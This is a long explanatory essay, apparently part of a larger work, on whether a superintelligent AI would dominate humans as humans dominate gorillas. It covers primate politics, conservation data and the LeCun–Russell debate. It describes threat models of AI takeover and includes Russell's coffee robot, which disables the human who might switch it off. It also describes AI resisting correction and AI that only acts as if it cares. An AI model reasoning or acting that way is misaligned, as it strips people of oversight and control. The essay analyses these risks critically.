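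The question comes up in *AI 2040*, a scenario and policy proposal from the AI Futures Project dated July 2026. It recommends that the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and has superintelligence arrive in 2040. Its epilogue discusses how to divide up space. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team moved this material out of the main scenario because they feared that discussing which type of auction should allocate galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

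In the epilogue, everyone gets a share of space and can sell it for assets on Earth, so people who were already rich could buy up others' shares. One commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* doubts that many would sell, because each person would hold about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe and there might not be enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority of the shares. But when Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the 1990s, many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the economy.

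#### Whether property would survive

Some critics think there would be no property to divide. A property right is a record that somebody with enough force upholds, and a superintelligence would have more force than any court. *Dos Capital* quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on legal title to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. The Aztecs had plenty of gold, but the Spanish took it. Even an AI that honoured contracts could probably talk people into signing everything away. Several AIs might respect each other's property, as countries respect each other's borders, but not humans' property. And an AI that cared about everyone equally would have little reason to preserve the fortunes of people who were rich when it arrived.

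This argument assumes that nothing in the AI's aims or orders would lead it to uphold existing titles. Greater force alone doesn't establish that. Police officers could rob most shopkeepers but usually don't, because their orders, habits and careers discourage it. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* points out that companies and governments each have an interest in making AIs obey them. If either succeeded, the AI might enforce property law because its makers benefited from it. Owners would then keep their wealth only as long as the people giving the orders wanted them to.

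Property on this scale would also be hard to police. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) notes that if someone conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years. A distant court would be little help to the owner. The article considers sending a superintelligent guard with every spacecraft, but the owner's claim would then depend on the guard's willingness to enforce it.

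#### Whether the differences would matter

Alexander thinks people who expect property to survive still worry too much about getting rich beforehand. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he jokes that the worst case is owning a terraformed moon in a galaxy belonging to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth.

Alexander argues in *Open Thread 415* that if the economy and the stock market grow a hundredfold, savings of $25,000 will become $2.5 million. People with no savings would need help, but redistributing 1% of the new total could keep people as well off as they are now, because it would equal everything people own today. After millionfold growth, 0.0001% would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government. Alexander accepts that people who lose their jobs early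 could suffer badly before the growth arrives, and that rule by a few oligarchs would be a serious danger. But he doubts that having eight-figure instead of six-figure wealth before the transition would bring "much more than pride".

Some inequality might not hurt anyone's pride. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a future in which the very rich have moved to a world of their own, so the average person in the year 10,000 has never met anyone with a different amount of wealth. By Stouffer's and Festinger's reasoning, people would not compare themselves with a trillionaire in another star system. They would still compare themselves with a neighbour who had a slightly bigger moon, and Alexander concedes that this might bother them.

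His case depends on extra wealth soon making little difference to a person's life. That is plausible for food, medicine and living space, which AI could make cheap, but less plausible for positional goods. The family whose $25,000 became $2.5 million still couldn't buy a house on the bay if everyone else's savings had grown as much. His calculations also depend on somebody choosing to redistribute wealth. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that democracies could still commit to peaceful redistribution in the far future. *Dos Capital* expects the same if voters keep meaningful control, but warns that people with no economic or military leverage would be relying on charity.

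Alexander doesn't expect people to stop wanting status, and suggests that they seek it through good deeds. According to legend, Veronica gave Jesus a cloth to wipe his face. She became a saint with churches worldwide, while nobody remembers the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem that year. Historians across millions of galaxies might study today's people just as closely. Fame is relative too, since not everyone can be the person historians find most interesting. But there are many ways to be admired, and seeking admiration by helping people does less harm than trying to be richer than them.

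#### Whether wealth would buy a longer life

Other critics of *AI 2040* reject the idea that great wealth would buy only luxuries. A mind that could live indefinitely would need energy to keep running, and even a galaxy contains a finite amount of usable energy. Someone with 1,000 galaxies could therefore live roughly 1,000 times as long as someone with one. Unlike a second mansion, a second century of life might be worth as much as the first. On this argument, a permanent underclass would die much sooner than the rich, even if its members lived comfortably.

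Having fewer resources would matter even to people who cared nothing for rank and never met anyone richer, because they would live fewer years. This assumes that resources limit a person's lifespan and that additional years keep their value. If one galaxy could sustain someone for a trillion years, 1,000 galaxies could sustain them for a quadrillion, but whether the owner of one galaxy has lost anything important depends on what years beyond the first trillion are worth to them. Lifespan might also be limited by something else, such as boredom or accidents, or the owner of 1,000 galaxies might use them to support other people.

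The proposed remedy is to forbid people to sell their shares of space, as many countries forbid them to sell their organs. This would stop the rich from buying years of life from other people, but it would also stop someone who didn't want to live for a trillion years from trading a distant galaxy for a house on the bay. Another option is to allocate only the nearest regions at first and leave the rest for later generations to divide, so that wealth when AI arrives doesn't determine the whole allocation.

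## The comparison with human dominance over other species

The argument from species dominance is that a superintelligence would have the kind of power over humans that humans now have over other animals. Gorillas have little say in what happens to their species, and humans could end up in the same position. The comparison also seems to support the argument from relative status, because a dominant gorilla has no more influence over mining in its forest than the lowest-ranking one. There is some evidence on how far this is true, because biologists have watched apes compete for rank while humans decided much of what happened to them.

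### History of the comparison

The comparison goes back at least to *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand and later a novelist, published in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* in 1863. Butler argued that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants had, with usefulness to humans taking the place of natural selection. In time, man would be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected the machines to treat people kindly, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build more of them. But he conceded that machines might one day reproduce by themselves, since people wanted them to. Butler ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed, adding that if this is impossible, humans are already enslaved.

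Butler may not have meant the idea seriously. He developed it in his novel *Erewhon*, but he wrote to Charles Darwin on 11 May 1872 that the chapter on machines only showed how someone could defend an absurd proposition with some ingenuity and distortion.

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, took up the idea in two BBC talks in 1951. In one, he said that pigs or rats could in theory supersede humans, but that nobody worries about this because people have lived with them for so long and they haven't become much cleverer. He thought machines might supersede humans far sooner, and that even if people kept control by switching off the power at strategic moments, humans as a species should feel "greatly humbled". In the other talk, he expected machines to take control eventually, as in *Erewhon*. He also predicted great opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs,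 so he expected machines to threaten some people's standing more than others'.

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that people who quote this often leave out the condition.

The comparison with gorillas began with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which observes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humans could come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called this the "gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In a passage quoted in Hemphill's review of the book, Russell says that the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally created the lineage leading to humans, and asks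 how gorillas feel about it. Russell writes in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that chimpanzees survive "only because we deign to allow it". Elon Musk has also compared humans to chimpanzees.

Russell's story is a little misleading as biology. Humans and gorillas both descend from apes that lived ten million years ago, and both lines have kept evolving since. A column in the Taipei Times (2024) repeats the story and wrongly adds that gorillas stayed at the same biological level as the shared ancestor.

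### The premises

The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave the argument its most explicit form in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), where he calls it the "second species" argument. He defends the claim that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that all of the following will happen:

1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
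3. Their goals will conflict with what humans want.
4. They will gain control of humanity's future.

In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo supports the second premise by arguing that many training environments reward pursuing goals, and that some of those goals will grow in scope when the AI meets new situations. He supports the third by arguing that human desires are complicated and that the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.

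Facts about gorillas are relevant almost entirely to the fourth premise. They suggest that a group much better at planning, communicating and inventing can end up deciding what happens to a group that is worse at these things. They can't show that anyone will build a superintelligence or that its goals would be bad for people.

Even on the fourth premise, Carlsmith calls the comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled what happens to mice. A large lead in intelligence therefore doesn't always bring dominance, and the argument works only if an AI's lead over humans would resemble the human lead over chimpanzees more than the chimpanzee lead over mice. Carlsmith also notes that human control over other species has limits, such as the difficulty of ridding a city of rats. And he doubts that intelligence best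 explains the control humans do have, since a single human without tools or education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

Another objection is that "more intelligent" has no clear meaning. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so nothing can simply be smarter than humans. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans for things such as digit sequences, but this hasn't protected them from humans. The example is weaker than he suggests, because *Do Young Chimpanzees Have Extraordinary Working Memory?* (Cook and Wilson, 2010) found that two students who had practised the task clearly outperformed the best-known chimpanzee. But his reply would work with any skill that doesn't help a species get what it wants. Humans could stay better than an AI at several things and still lose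 control to it if those things didn't affect who had control.

If all four premises are true, humanity loses control of its future. Rank among humans might still matter to humans, depending on what happens inside a dominated group.

### How dominant humans are

One rough measure of human dominance is biomass, the total weight of all living members of a group. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues published estimates for the world's mammals in 2023 and 2025. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) summarises the 2023 estimates, in which humans make up 36% of the total, livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals, including whales, the remaining 5%. Domestic and feral dogs together weigh about as much as all wild land mammals.

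In 1850, wild mammals weighed about as much as humans and their domesticated mammals together. Since then, according to the Weizmann Institute, the biomass of wild mammals has fallen by about 70%, while that of humans has grown by roughly 700% and that of domesticated mammals by 400%.

| | Around 1850 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and domesticated mammals | 200 million tonnes | 1,100 million tonnes |
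| Wild mammals | 200 million tonnes | 60 million tonnes |
| Wild share of the total | 50% | 5% |

The figures for 1850 are rough, especially for wild animals, because few people were counting them. A Nature Asia summary says only that wild mammals declined by more than half. Today's wild total is also uncertain because it relies on population reports for about 6% of land species and a statistical model for the rest. However, Our World in Data judges that the errors could shift the wild share by only a few percentage points.

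A species' share of biomass is a poor guide to its power, however. Cattle make up 38% of mammal biomass, slightly more than humans, but they have no power and are numerous only because people want beef and milk. Butler thought that the human appetite for meat had on balance made farm animals happier, though few people who have seen a modern pig farm would agree. Biomass does measure how thoroughly human wants now determine which mammals exist. Humans could likewise become very numerous under a superintelligence just because it had a use for them.

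### Two kinds of gorilla

The two subspecies of eastern gorilla show more directly how an animal's fate can depend on human aims. Mountain gorillas live in two small areas on the borders of Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Grauer's gorillas live in the lowlands and mountains of eastern Congo, some of them not far from the mountain gorillas.

In the early 1980s, about 250 mountain gorillas remained in the Virunga volcanoes, the larger of their two areas. A 2016 census found 604 there, and by 2018 the total for both areas was 1,063. Grauer's gorillas, however, have declined. *Catastrophic Decline of World's Largest Primate* (2016) reports a loss of about 80% from the 16,900 estimated in surveys in 1994–95. In 2021, after surveying more of the forest, the Wildlife Conservation Society and its partners raised the estimate of survivors to about 6,800, which still implies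 a fall of roughly 60%.

The decline began with a human conflict. The Rwandan genocide of 1994 sent hundreds of thousands of refugees into Congo and helped start a civil war that continued until 2003 and killed an estimated five million people. Armed groups fought over mining sites, and *Primates in peril* describes militias and illegal miners hunting apes for meat while they prospected for gold, tin and coltan, an ore used in electronics. Most of these people had nothing against gorillas, but they were hungry and armed, and the gorillas were nearby.

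Mountain gorillas lived through the same wars, but people had strong reasons to protect them. Tourists pay a great deal to see them, and governments and charities pay for guards and vets. In *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (2011), Martha Robbins and colleagues compared groups within the Virunga population. Groups that were used to people and had daily visits from rangers grew by about 4% a year over four decades, while the other groups shrank slightly. The comparison isn't a perfect experiment, because people chose which groups to get used to visitors. But both sets of gorillas belonged to the same subspecies and lived in the same mountains, so it is hard to explain the difference by anything the gorillas did.

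Which males were dominant mattered within a group, but nothing in these accounts suggests that it mattered to either subspecies as a whole. When a group's only adult male dies, for example, males from outside may kill the group's infants. So a mother gorilla had good reason to care how strong her group's leader was, even though he could not affect the price of coltan.

It matters a great deal to gorillas which humans control their forest. A park authority and a militia want different things from it, and the outcome of their struggle matters more to a gorilla than any struggle between gorillas. If several AIs with different aims competed for control, humans could be in the same position, with little influence over a contest that decided how they lived.

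### Chimpanzee politics at Arnhem

Frans de Waal's *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982) gives a detailed account of rank in a group of chimpanzees whose food and space humans controlled. De Waal spent several years watching about two dozen chimpanzees at the zoo in Arnhem, in the Netherlands. They lived on an island of less than a hectare and slept indoors, where keepers fed them in small groups, which limited fights over food.

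Three adult male chimpanzees competed for the top position. Yeroen, the oldest, held it until 1976, when Luit displaced him after weeks of confrontations in which Luit also attacked or drove off the females who supported Yeroen. Nikkie, the youngest, then displaced Luit with Yeroen's help. Yeroen was no longer strong enough to lead, but Nikkie couldn't stay on top without him, so Yeroen got to mate more often than his own strength would have allowed. When the alliance broke down in 1980, Luit took over again. A few weeks later, Nikkie and Yeroen attacked him in their night quarters, and he died of his wounds.

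These events fit the claim that animals keep competing for rank under a stronger party's control. None of the males' victories gained the colony a larger island or a way off it. The stakes were still high for the males, who were competing for access to females, and Luit lost his life.

The keepers also had partial control over breeding. They chose which animals lived in the colony and could have separated them, but within those limits rank affected who mated with whom. The keepers influenced rank too. De Waal reports that Mama, an old female, led the colony before the males arrived. She attacked the newcomers, so the staff temporarily removed her and an ally, and when she came back Yeroen was in charge. A stronger party that interferes this way partly determines rank, even if it has no interest in who wins.

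Captivity probably made Luit's death more likely, since he couldn't leave, without being the reason the males were rivals. Wild chimpanzees also compete for rank and sometimes kill one another. Michael Wilson and colleagues (2014) collected records from 18 chimpanzee communities for *Lethal Aggression in Pan Is Better Explained by Adaptive Strategies than Human Impacts*. They counted 152 observed, inferred or suspected killings and found that human disturbance did not explain where they happened.

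### Mike and the kerosene cans

At Gombe, in Tanzania, a chimpanzee named Mike rose in rank by using human equipment. Jane Goodall, who began studying wild chimpanzees there in 1960, tells the story in *In the Shadow of Man* (1971). Mike was among the lowest-ranking adult males. Male chimpanzees try to intimidate each other with charging displays, in which they run, drag branches and throw rocks. Mike took empty kerosene cans from Goodall's camp and knocked them along in front of him as he charged, sometimes three at a time. The other males fled from the terrible noise. Within months, in 1964, he had replaced Goliath as the top male, apparently without a serious fight. Goodall's team eventually put the cans out of his reach, but he kept his position for about six years.

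The cans don't explain everything, since other males had access to them and occasionally used them, but only Mike learned to do it so well. The humans at Gombe had also made high rank more useful by handing out bananas to attract chimpanzees to the camp. A strong male can monopolise a pile of bananas more easily than fruit scattered through a forest. In *Artificial Feeding of Chimpanzees and Baboons in Their Natural Habitat*, Richard Wrangham (1974) found that the feeding increased aggression. The anthropologist Margaret Power argued in *The Egalitarians, Human and Chimpanzee* (1991) that the feeding had created the hierarchy itself. Her claim is hard to maintain now, because researchers have found ranked males in communities that nobody fed.

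The humans supplied both the weapon and part of the prize without meaning to affect chimpanzee politics. At Arnhem, by contrast, the keepers' way of feeding left the chimpanzees less to fight over. An AI that gave each person a protected share could likewise leave people less to fight over.

Mike's success raised his rank among chimpanzees but did not change how much power chimpanzees had relative to humans. In 1966, while he was the top male, a polio epidemic that had probably spread from people killed several of the Gombe chimpanzees and partly paralysed others. Mike could do nothing about it, but Goodall's team gave the rest a vaccine hidden in bananas. Chimpanzees also had no part in the Tanzanian government's decision two years later to make the area a national park, which protected it from farming and logging.

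A person with early access to a powerful AI might gain power over other people, as Mike did over Goliath with his kerosene cans, while humans as a whole lost influence. But a kerosene can is only a noisy tool, with no aims and no ability to carry out instructions. Someone whom a superintelligence obeyed would have far more than that. Nothing that happened at Gombe resembles that case, since Mike never got Goodall to act for him against the other males.

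### Humans would design the AI

The most important difference between humans' situation and gorillas' is that humans would build the AI that might dominate them. Carlsmith considers this a more serious problem for the comparison than the example of mice, because chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people will control many aspects of how they build AI and what they let it do. They can choose its training, test it, restrict it or decline to build it. Bostrom similarly writes in *Superintelligence* that humans "get to make the first move".

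How much this helps depends on whether the designers can produce the aims they intend. Carlsmith finds the parallel between evolution and current training methods sobering. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it gave them desires that used to lead to children rather than a desire for descendants as such, so many people now use contraception. AI training also rewards behaviour, and an AI can behave well in training for reasons its designers wouldn't like. Unlike evolution, designers can inspect the results and try again, but they might not get another attempt once a system can resist correction.

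AI systems also learn from human writing, whereas humans did not learn their values from gorillas. A superintelligence trained on human writing would probably understand what people care about. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that a program clever enough to subvert society while pursuing goals set by humans would have to understand the problems it was causing people. Russell answers that it could understand them and not count them as problems. Similarly, the militiamen who shot gorillas presumably knew that the gorillas didn't want to be shot. Learning from human writing might also give an AI some concern for people, but we can't determine from the comparison with gorillas whether it would.

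Declining to build a superintelligence is hard because everyone able to build one would have to decline. Good began his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 autobiographical note, he suspected that "survival" should have been "extinction", and he thought that international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines from taking over. The ancestors of gorillas could not choose whether humans evolved, whereas humanity can choose whether to build a superintelligence, but only if its companies and governments can agree.

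The power to design AI is also very unequally shared. A few thousand people might decide how to train a superintelligence, and a few dozen of them might have the final say. Their position would be quite unlike a gorilla's, but someone with no influence over the project, and no vote in any country that regulated it, would be much closer to a gorilla from the start. Human design of AI is the best objection to the argument from species dominance, but it also gives a reason to think that rank among humans matters greatly before a superintelligence exists.

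These differences limit what the comparison can prove. It shows that one group of intelligent animals can lose control of its future to another, and that neither physical strength nor established dominance necessarily prevents this. But it can't be used to estimate how likely humans are to lose control to a superintelligent AI, because humans are the only species to have gained this much control over others, and no known species has designed its own superior.

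The choice of animal also affects the conclusion. Dogs suggest that humans would live in comfort with their breeding supervised. Cattle suggest large numbers and early slaughter. Grauer's gorillas, which people have harmed while looking for metal, suggest an AI that harms humans while pursuing something else. Rats have thrived around humans despite being unwanted. All these animals are less intelligent than humans, so the gap in intelligence cannot explain why they have fared so differently. Human aims explain much of the difference, along with the animals' ability to live alongside people. Choosing the right comparison for a superintelligence would therefore require knowing its aims, and once those were known, the comparison would add little.

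### Mothers, pets and parasites

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, finds one encouraging precedent in a baby's control over its mother, which he thinks is the only known case of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one. Rogelberg (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with maternal instincts*, reports a talk Hinton gave in Las Vegas that August. Hinton expects any capable AI agent to try to stay in existence and gain more control, so he thinks attempts to keep it submissive will fail. He proposes making it care for people as a mother cares for her baby.

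The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, speaking at the same conference, thought this was the wrong way to frame the problem and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Her objection has force even if the plan works, because a baby has very little agency. It can get its mother to feed it by crying, and may get different food by spitting it out, but she decides where it lives, whom it meets and which of its wishes to ignore. Babies also grow up, and good mothers help them become independent, whereas humans might remain dependent on a superintelligence forever. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, denies that intelligence brings a desire to dominate, but he described Hinton's idea as a simplified version of his own proposal to build obedience and empathy into an AI's design.

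Maternal care is also less reliable than the comparison suggests. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy collected evidence in *Mother Nature* (1999) that human mothers' commitment depends on their circumstances, and that mothers with too little food or support have often abandoned newborns. Most mothers do care for their babies, but natural selection favored that care over millions of years. Nobody knows how to train similar care into an AI and be sure that it will last.

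Even a superintelligence as devoted to humans as a mother is to her children wouldn't necessarily make them equal to one another. Parents have favourites, and siblings compete for attention. If a superintelligence cared for every human but responded most to those who complained loudest, it would give people a new incentive to complain loudly.

Pets, like Hinton's example, show that influence over people is possible without human intelligence. *The Cry Embedded Within the Purr* (McComb et al., 2009) found that when cats purr for food, the sound contains a high-pitched element similar to a baby's cry. People judged these purrs more urgent than ordinary ones, even if they had never owned a cat. The cat gets fed by appealing to an instinct that evolved for the care of human infants. But its owner may still have it neutered, keep it indoors for life and decide when it dies. Pugs have benefited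 from people's liking for flat faces, but that face shape leaves many of them struggling to breathe.

Parasites can control a host that has no affection for them. *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite, reproduces sexually only in cats, which can catch it by eating infected rats. Manuel Berdoy and colleagues (2000) reported in *Fatal Attraction in Rats Infected with Toxoplasma gondii* that infected rats lost their usual aversion to the smell of cats, and that some seemed drawn to it. The parasite has no brain, but over a very long time natural selection has adapted it to benefit from a weakness in the rat's nervous system.

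These cases show that a less intelligent party can sometimes steer a more intelligent one in particular ways, if the more intelligent one's makeup allows it. Unlike cats and parasites, humans could try to build this kind of influence in deliberately. But a superintelligence might be able to inspect itself and remove the weakness, which a rat can't do. Hinton answers that a mother who cares about her baby wouldn't want to lose her maternal instinct, because she doesn't want the baby to die. That is plausible for an AI that already cares about people by the time it can alter itself, but an AI that had only learned to act as if it cared wouldn't have this reason to leave itself unchanged.

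## Does greater intelligence bring greater power?

The argument from species dominance relies on the idea that superior intelligence brings superior power. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, rejects that idea. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain, but he doesn't think they will be in charge.

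### LeCun's argument

LeCun made part of his case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal, but doesn't supply the goal. Primates use their intelligence to climb social hierarchies because natural selection gave them a drive to climb. Not all intelligent animals do this. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, and female orangutans live mostly alone and don't seek dominance. Males of both species do fight over mates, so Zador and LeCun suspect that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

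He later added a claim about who would set the agenda. In The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he expects humans to stay on top even after AIs surpass them in everything. His full argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Among humans, the smartest people don't rule.
2. The drive to dominate is separate from intelligence.
3. People will design AIs without that drive.
4. So humans will remain the "apex species", the one that sets the agenda.

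LeCun's model for the third step is a brilliant staff member who doesn't want the boss's job. Futurism's *Yann Thoughts* quotes his prediction that AI assistants will have "hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". Similarly, in a passage that appears in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), the psychologist Steven Pinker complains that people who fear AI project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

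Many people who worry about AI accept the second step. Bostrom defends a version of it, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, and finds it alarming because it implies that intelligence alone wouldn't give an AI good goals. The dispute is mainly about the other two steps and whether an AI would need a drive to dominate in order to take control.

### Power as a means to something else

An AI might seek power because power helps with almost any goal. When LeCun shared the 2019 article online, Russell replied with a simple model, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, but the robot has a button that would switch off the human first. If the chance of the human interfering is 1%, the robot delivers the coffee 99% of the time when it leaves the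 human alone and every time when it presses the button. Pressing the button is therefore the best plan, even though nobody gave the robot any wish to survive or dominate.

Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If pressing the button carried a 5% chance that other people would destroy the robot before it fetched the coffee, the robot would do better to accept the 1% risk. But the threat of retaliation protects people only while they can retaliate effectively. Once the robot was capable enough to reduce the risk from retaliation below 1%, pressing the button would again be the best plan. So an AI could behave well for years and then have a reason to take control purely because it had become more capable.

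Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell answered that people should also want to avoid this outcome, in which nobody is hurt but humans lose control.

LeCun argued that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, and that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. If a safeguard failed, he said, people could change the objective or send in a specialised AI to stop the first one. He also thinks that goals an agent adopts as a means to something else are much weaker than built-in drives.

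LeCun mentioned in his defence that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that a company full of experts had therefore put the wrong objective into a system reaching billions of people, and had discovered the mistake afterwards. Facebook could correct it because the system could not resist. The example supports Russell's view that clever people can choose bad objectives and LeCun's view that they can fix them, at least in systems much weaker than a superintelligence.

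Bengio thought the disagreement was mainly about whether people could keep a machine's goals close enough to their own. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and that Russell would not. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Why They Disagree*, which uses AI models to break podcast interviews into premises. They compare LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. Both men consider human extinction unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

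Competition might also give AIs a drive for power that their designers never intended. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* describes the view of Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, that rivalry among companies and armed forces acts on AIs as natural selection and will make them selfish. Whether it does depends on which traits buyers reward. Dog breeders also select for traits, and they have mostly produced obedient animals. But an army might prefer the AI commander that won the most battles, even if it was hard to recall.

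### Clever advisers

LeCun is right that the smartest people don't usually rule. For *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018), Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer examined the scores of more than a million Swedish men on tests taken at about 18 for military service. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, but hardly any of the men who scored that well ran a large company.

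The effects of small gaps in ability are weak evidence about a superintelligence, because large gaps can have very different effects. In chess, a player rated 50 points above an opponent can expect to score only about 57% of the available points, whereas the best programs would take nearly all of them against Magnus Carlsen. Someone who had only seen games between near-equals could easily conclude that skill didn't matter much.

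Leaders also have ways of controlling clever staff that might not work on an AI. A president can ask a second adviser to check the first, and can fire either. The advisers need their salaries and fear prison. These controls sometimes fail even among people. The last Merovingian kings of the Franks left the government to officials called mayors of the palace, and in 751 one of them, Pepin, deposed the king and took the crown.

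### What made humans dominant

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans dominate other animals because of culture rather than individual brainpower. People copy skills from one another and improve them over generations, until the group knows far more than anyone could work out alone.

Henrich describes intelligent people who struggled because they lacked the local culture. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived comfortably. The Yandruwandha gave them cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers then made their own but skipped steps that probably removed a harmful enzyme, and they wasted away despite eating plenty. Knowledge can also disappear. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Inuit in northwest Greenland, and the survivors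 could no longer make kayaks or bows until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived about forty years later and taught them.

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward, involved space, quantities and causes. The social tasks included copying someone's solution to a problem and following a person's gaze.

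| | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The children were ahead only on the tasks that test skills people use to learn from each other, which fits Henrich's view. If humans were simply cleverer all round, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task. But humans ran all the tests, so only the children were dealing with their own species, as De Waal and several other primatologists objected in 2008. Toddlers are also still developing. Victoria Wobber and colleagues (2014) found that children and apes did about equally well on physical tasks at age two, but that the children were ahead by age four. Either two years of learning from other people or brain growth could explain the change.

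Henrich illustrates the power of sharing with two imaginary tribes, the Geniuses and the Butterflies. Each Genius has a 1 in 10 chance of inventing the fishing rod in a lifetime, and each Butterfly has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Geniuses have one friend each, while Butterflies have ten. Anyone has a 50% chance of learning the invention from each friend who has it. If q is the share of Geniuses who end up with a rod, then q = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5q, which gives about 18%. The same reasoning gives 99.9% for the Butterflies, although almost none of them invented it.

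### AIs that copy themselves

If individual intelligence made humans dominant, an AI much cleverer than any person might be able to take control on its own. If culture did, a single brilliant AI could be as helpless in an unfamiliar situation as Burke and Wills were, and it would have to compete with a civilisation of eight billion people rather than with one person.

AIs could, however, be much better than humans at acquiring and passing on culture. Training already gives them a great deal of what people have written down. Developers can copy a trained model exactly, so a skill that took one system months to learn could reach a million others within hours. A surgeon needs over a decade to pass on their skill to just a few students.

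Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI each have a Butterfly's 1 in 1,000 chance of making some invention. If any copy that makes it instantly shares it with the rest, the chance that all 1,000 end up with the invention is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. So if Henrich is right, AIs might not need to be individually smarter than people to overtake them.

The calculation treats the copies' attempts as independent, which overstates their combined chance of success. Identical systems tend to have the same blind spots, so if one copy fails because it lacks some idea, the other 999 may fail too. Some knowledge has also never been written down, and finding out whether a drug works still takes months, however fast the copies communicate. The copies also might not cooperate. Two copies working for rival companies might keep secrets from each other.

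### Does intelligence help a species survive?

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) doubts that general intelligence is good for the species that has it. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years and *Homo sapiens* for about 300,000. Small bodies and unfussy diets helped animals survive mass extinctions, but there is no sign that large brains did. Klotz cites research that larger-brained birds have lower mortality rates, but also research that larger-brained mammals face a higher risk of extinction because they breed slowly. His main argument is that humans are the only species whose way of life threatens its own existence, for example through nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. He thinks even a well-aligned AI would have this problem, because its ability to change the world would exceed its ability to predict the results.

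The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair because it sets the age of a whole group against that of one species. Mammals as a group go back more than 200 million years. The comparison also selects a group that survived. Trilobites were no more intelligent than horseshoe crabs, and they died out after about 270 million years. The last of the five great mass extinctions happened 66 million years ago, before any species had anything like human intelligence, so none of the five shows whether such intelligence helps a species survive. Klotz accepts that a sufficiently advanced species might avert an asteroid impact but calls this speculative. It became less speculative in 2022, when NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

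His point about self-made dangers is harder to dismiss, though it rests on one species that hasn't yet gone extinct. But survival and power are different. Drug companies catch hundreds of thousands of horseshoe crabs a year and drain some of their blood to test vaccines for contamination. The crabs may well outlast the companies, but they have no say in whether they are caught and bled. An AI could likewise dominate humans for a century and then destroy itself, and it would still have decided how people lived during that time.

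### How large a disadvantage can skill overcome?

A new superintelligence might start with far fewer resources than the people around it, who would own the buildings, power stations and weapons. Chess gives a rough idea of how far skill can make up for such a disadvantage, because the stronger player can start with pieces missing. Volunteers have built versions of Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, for such games.

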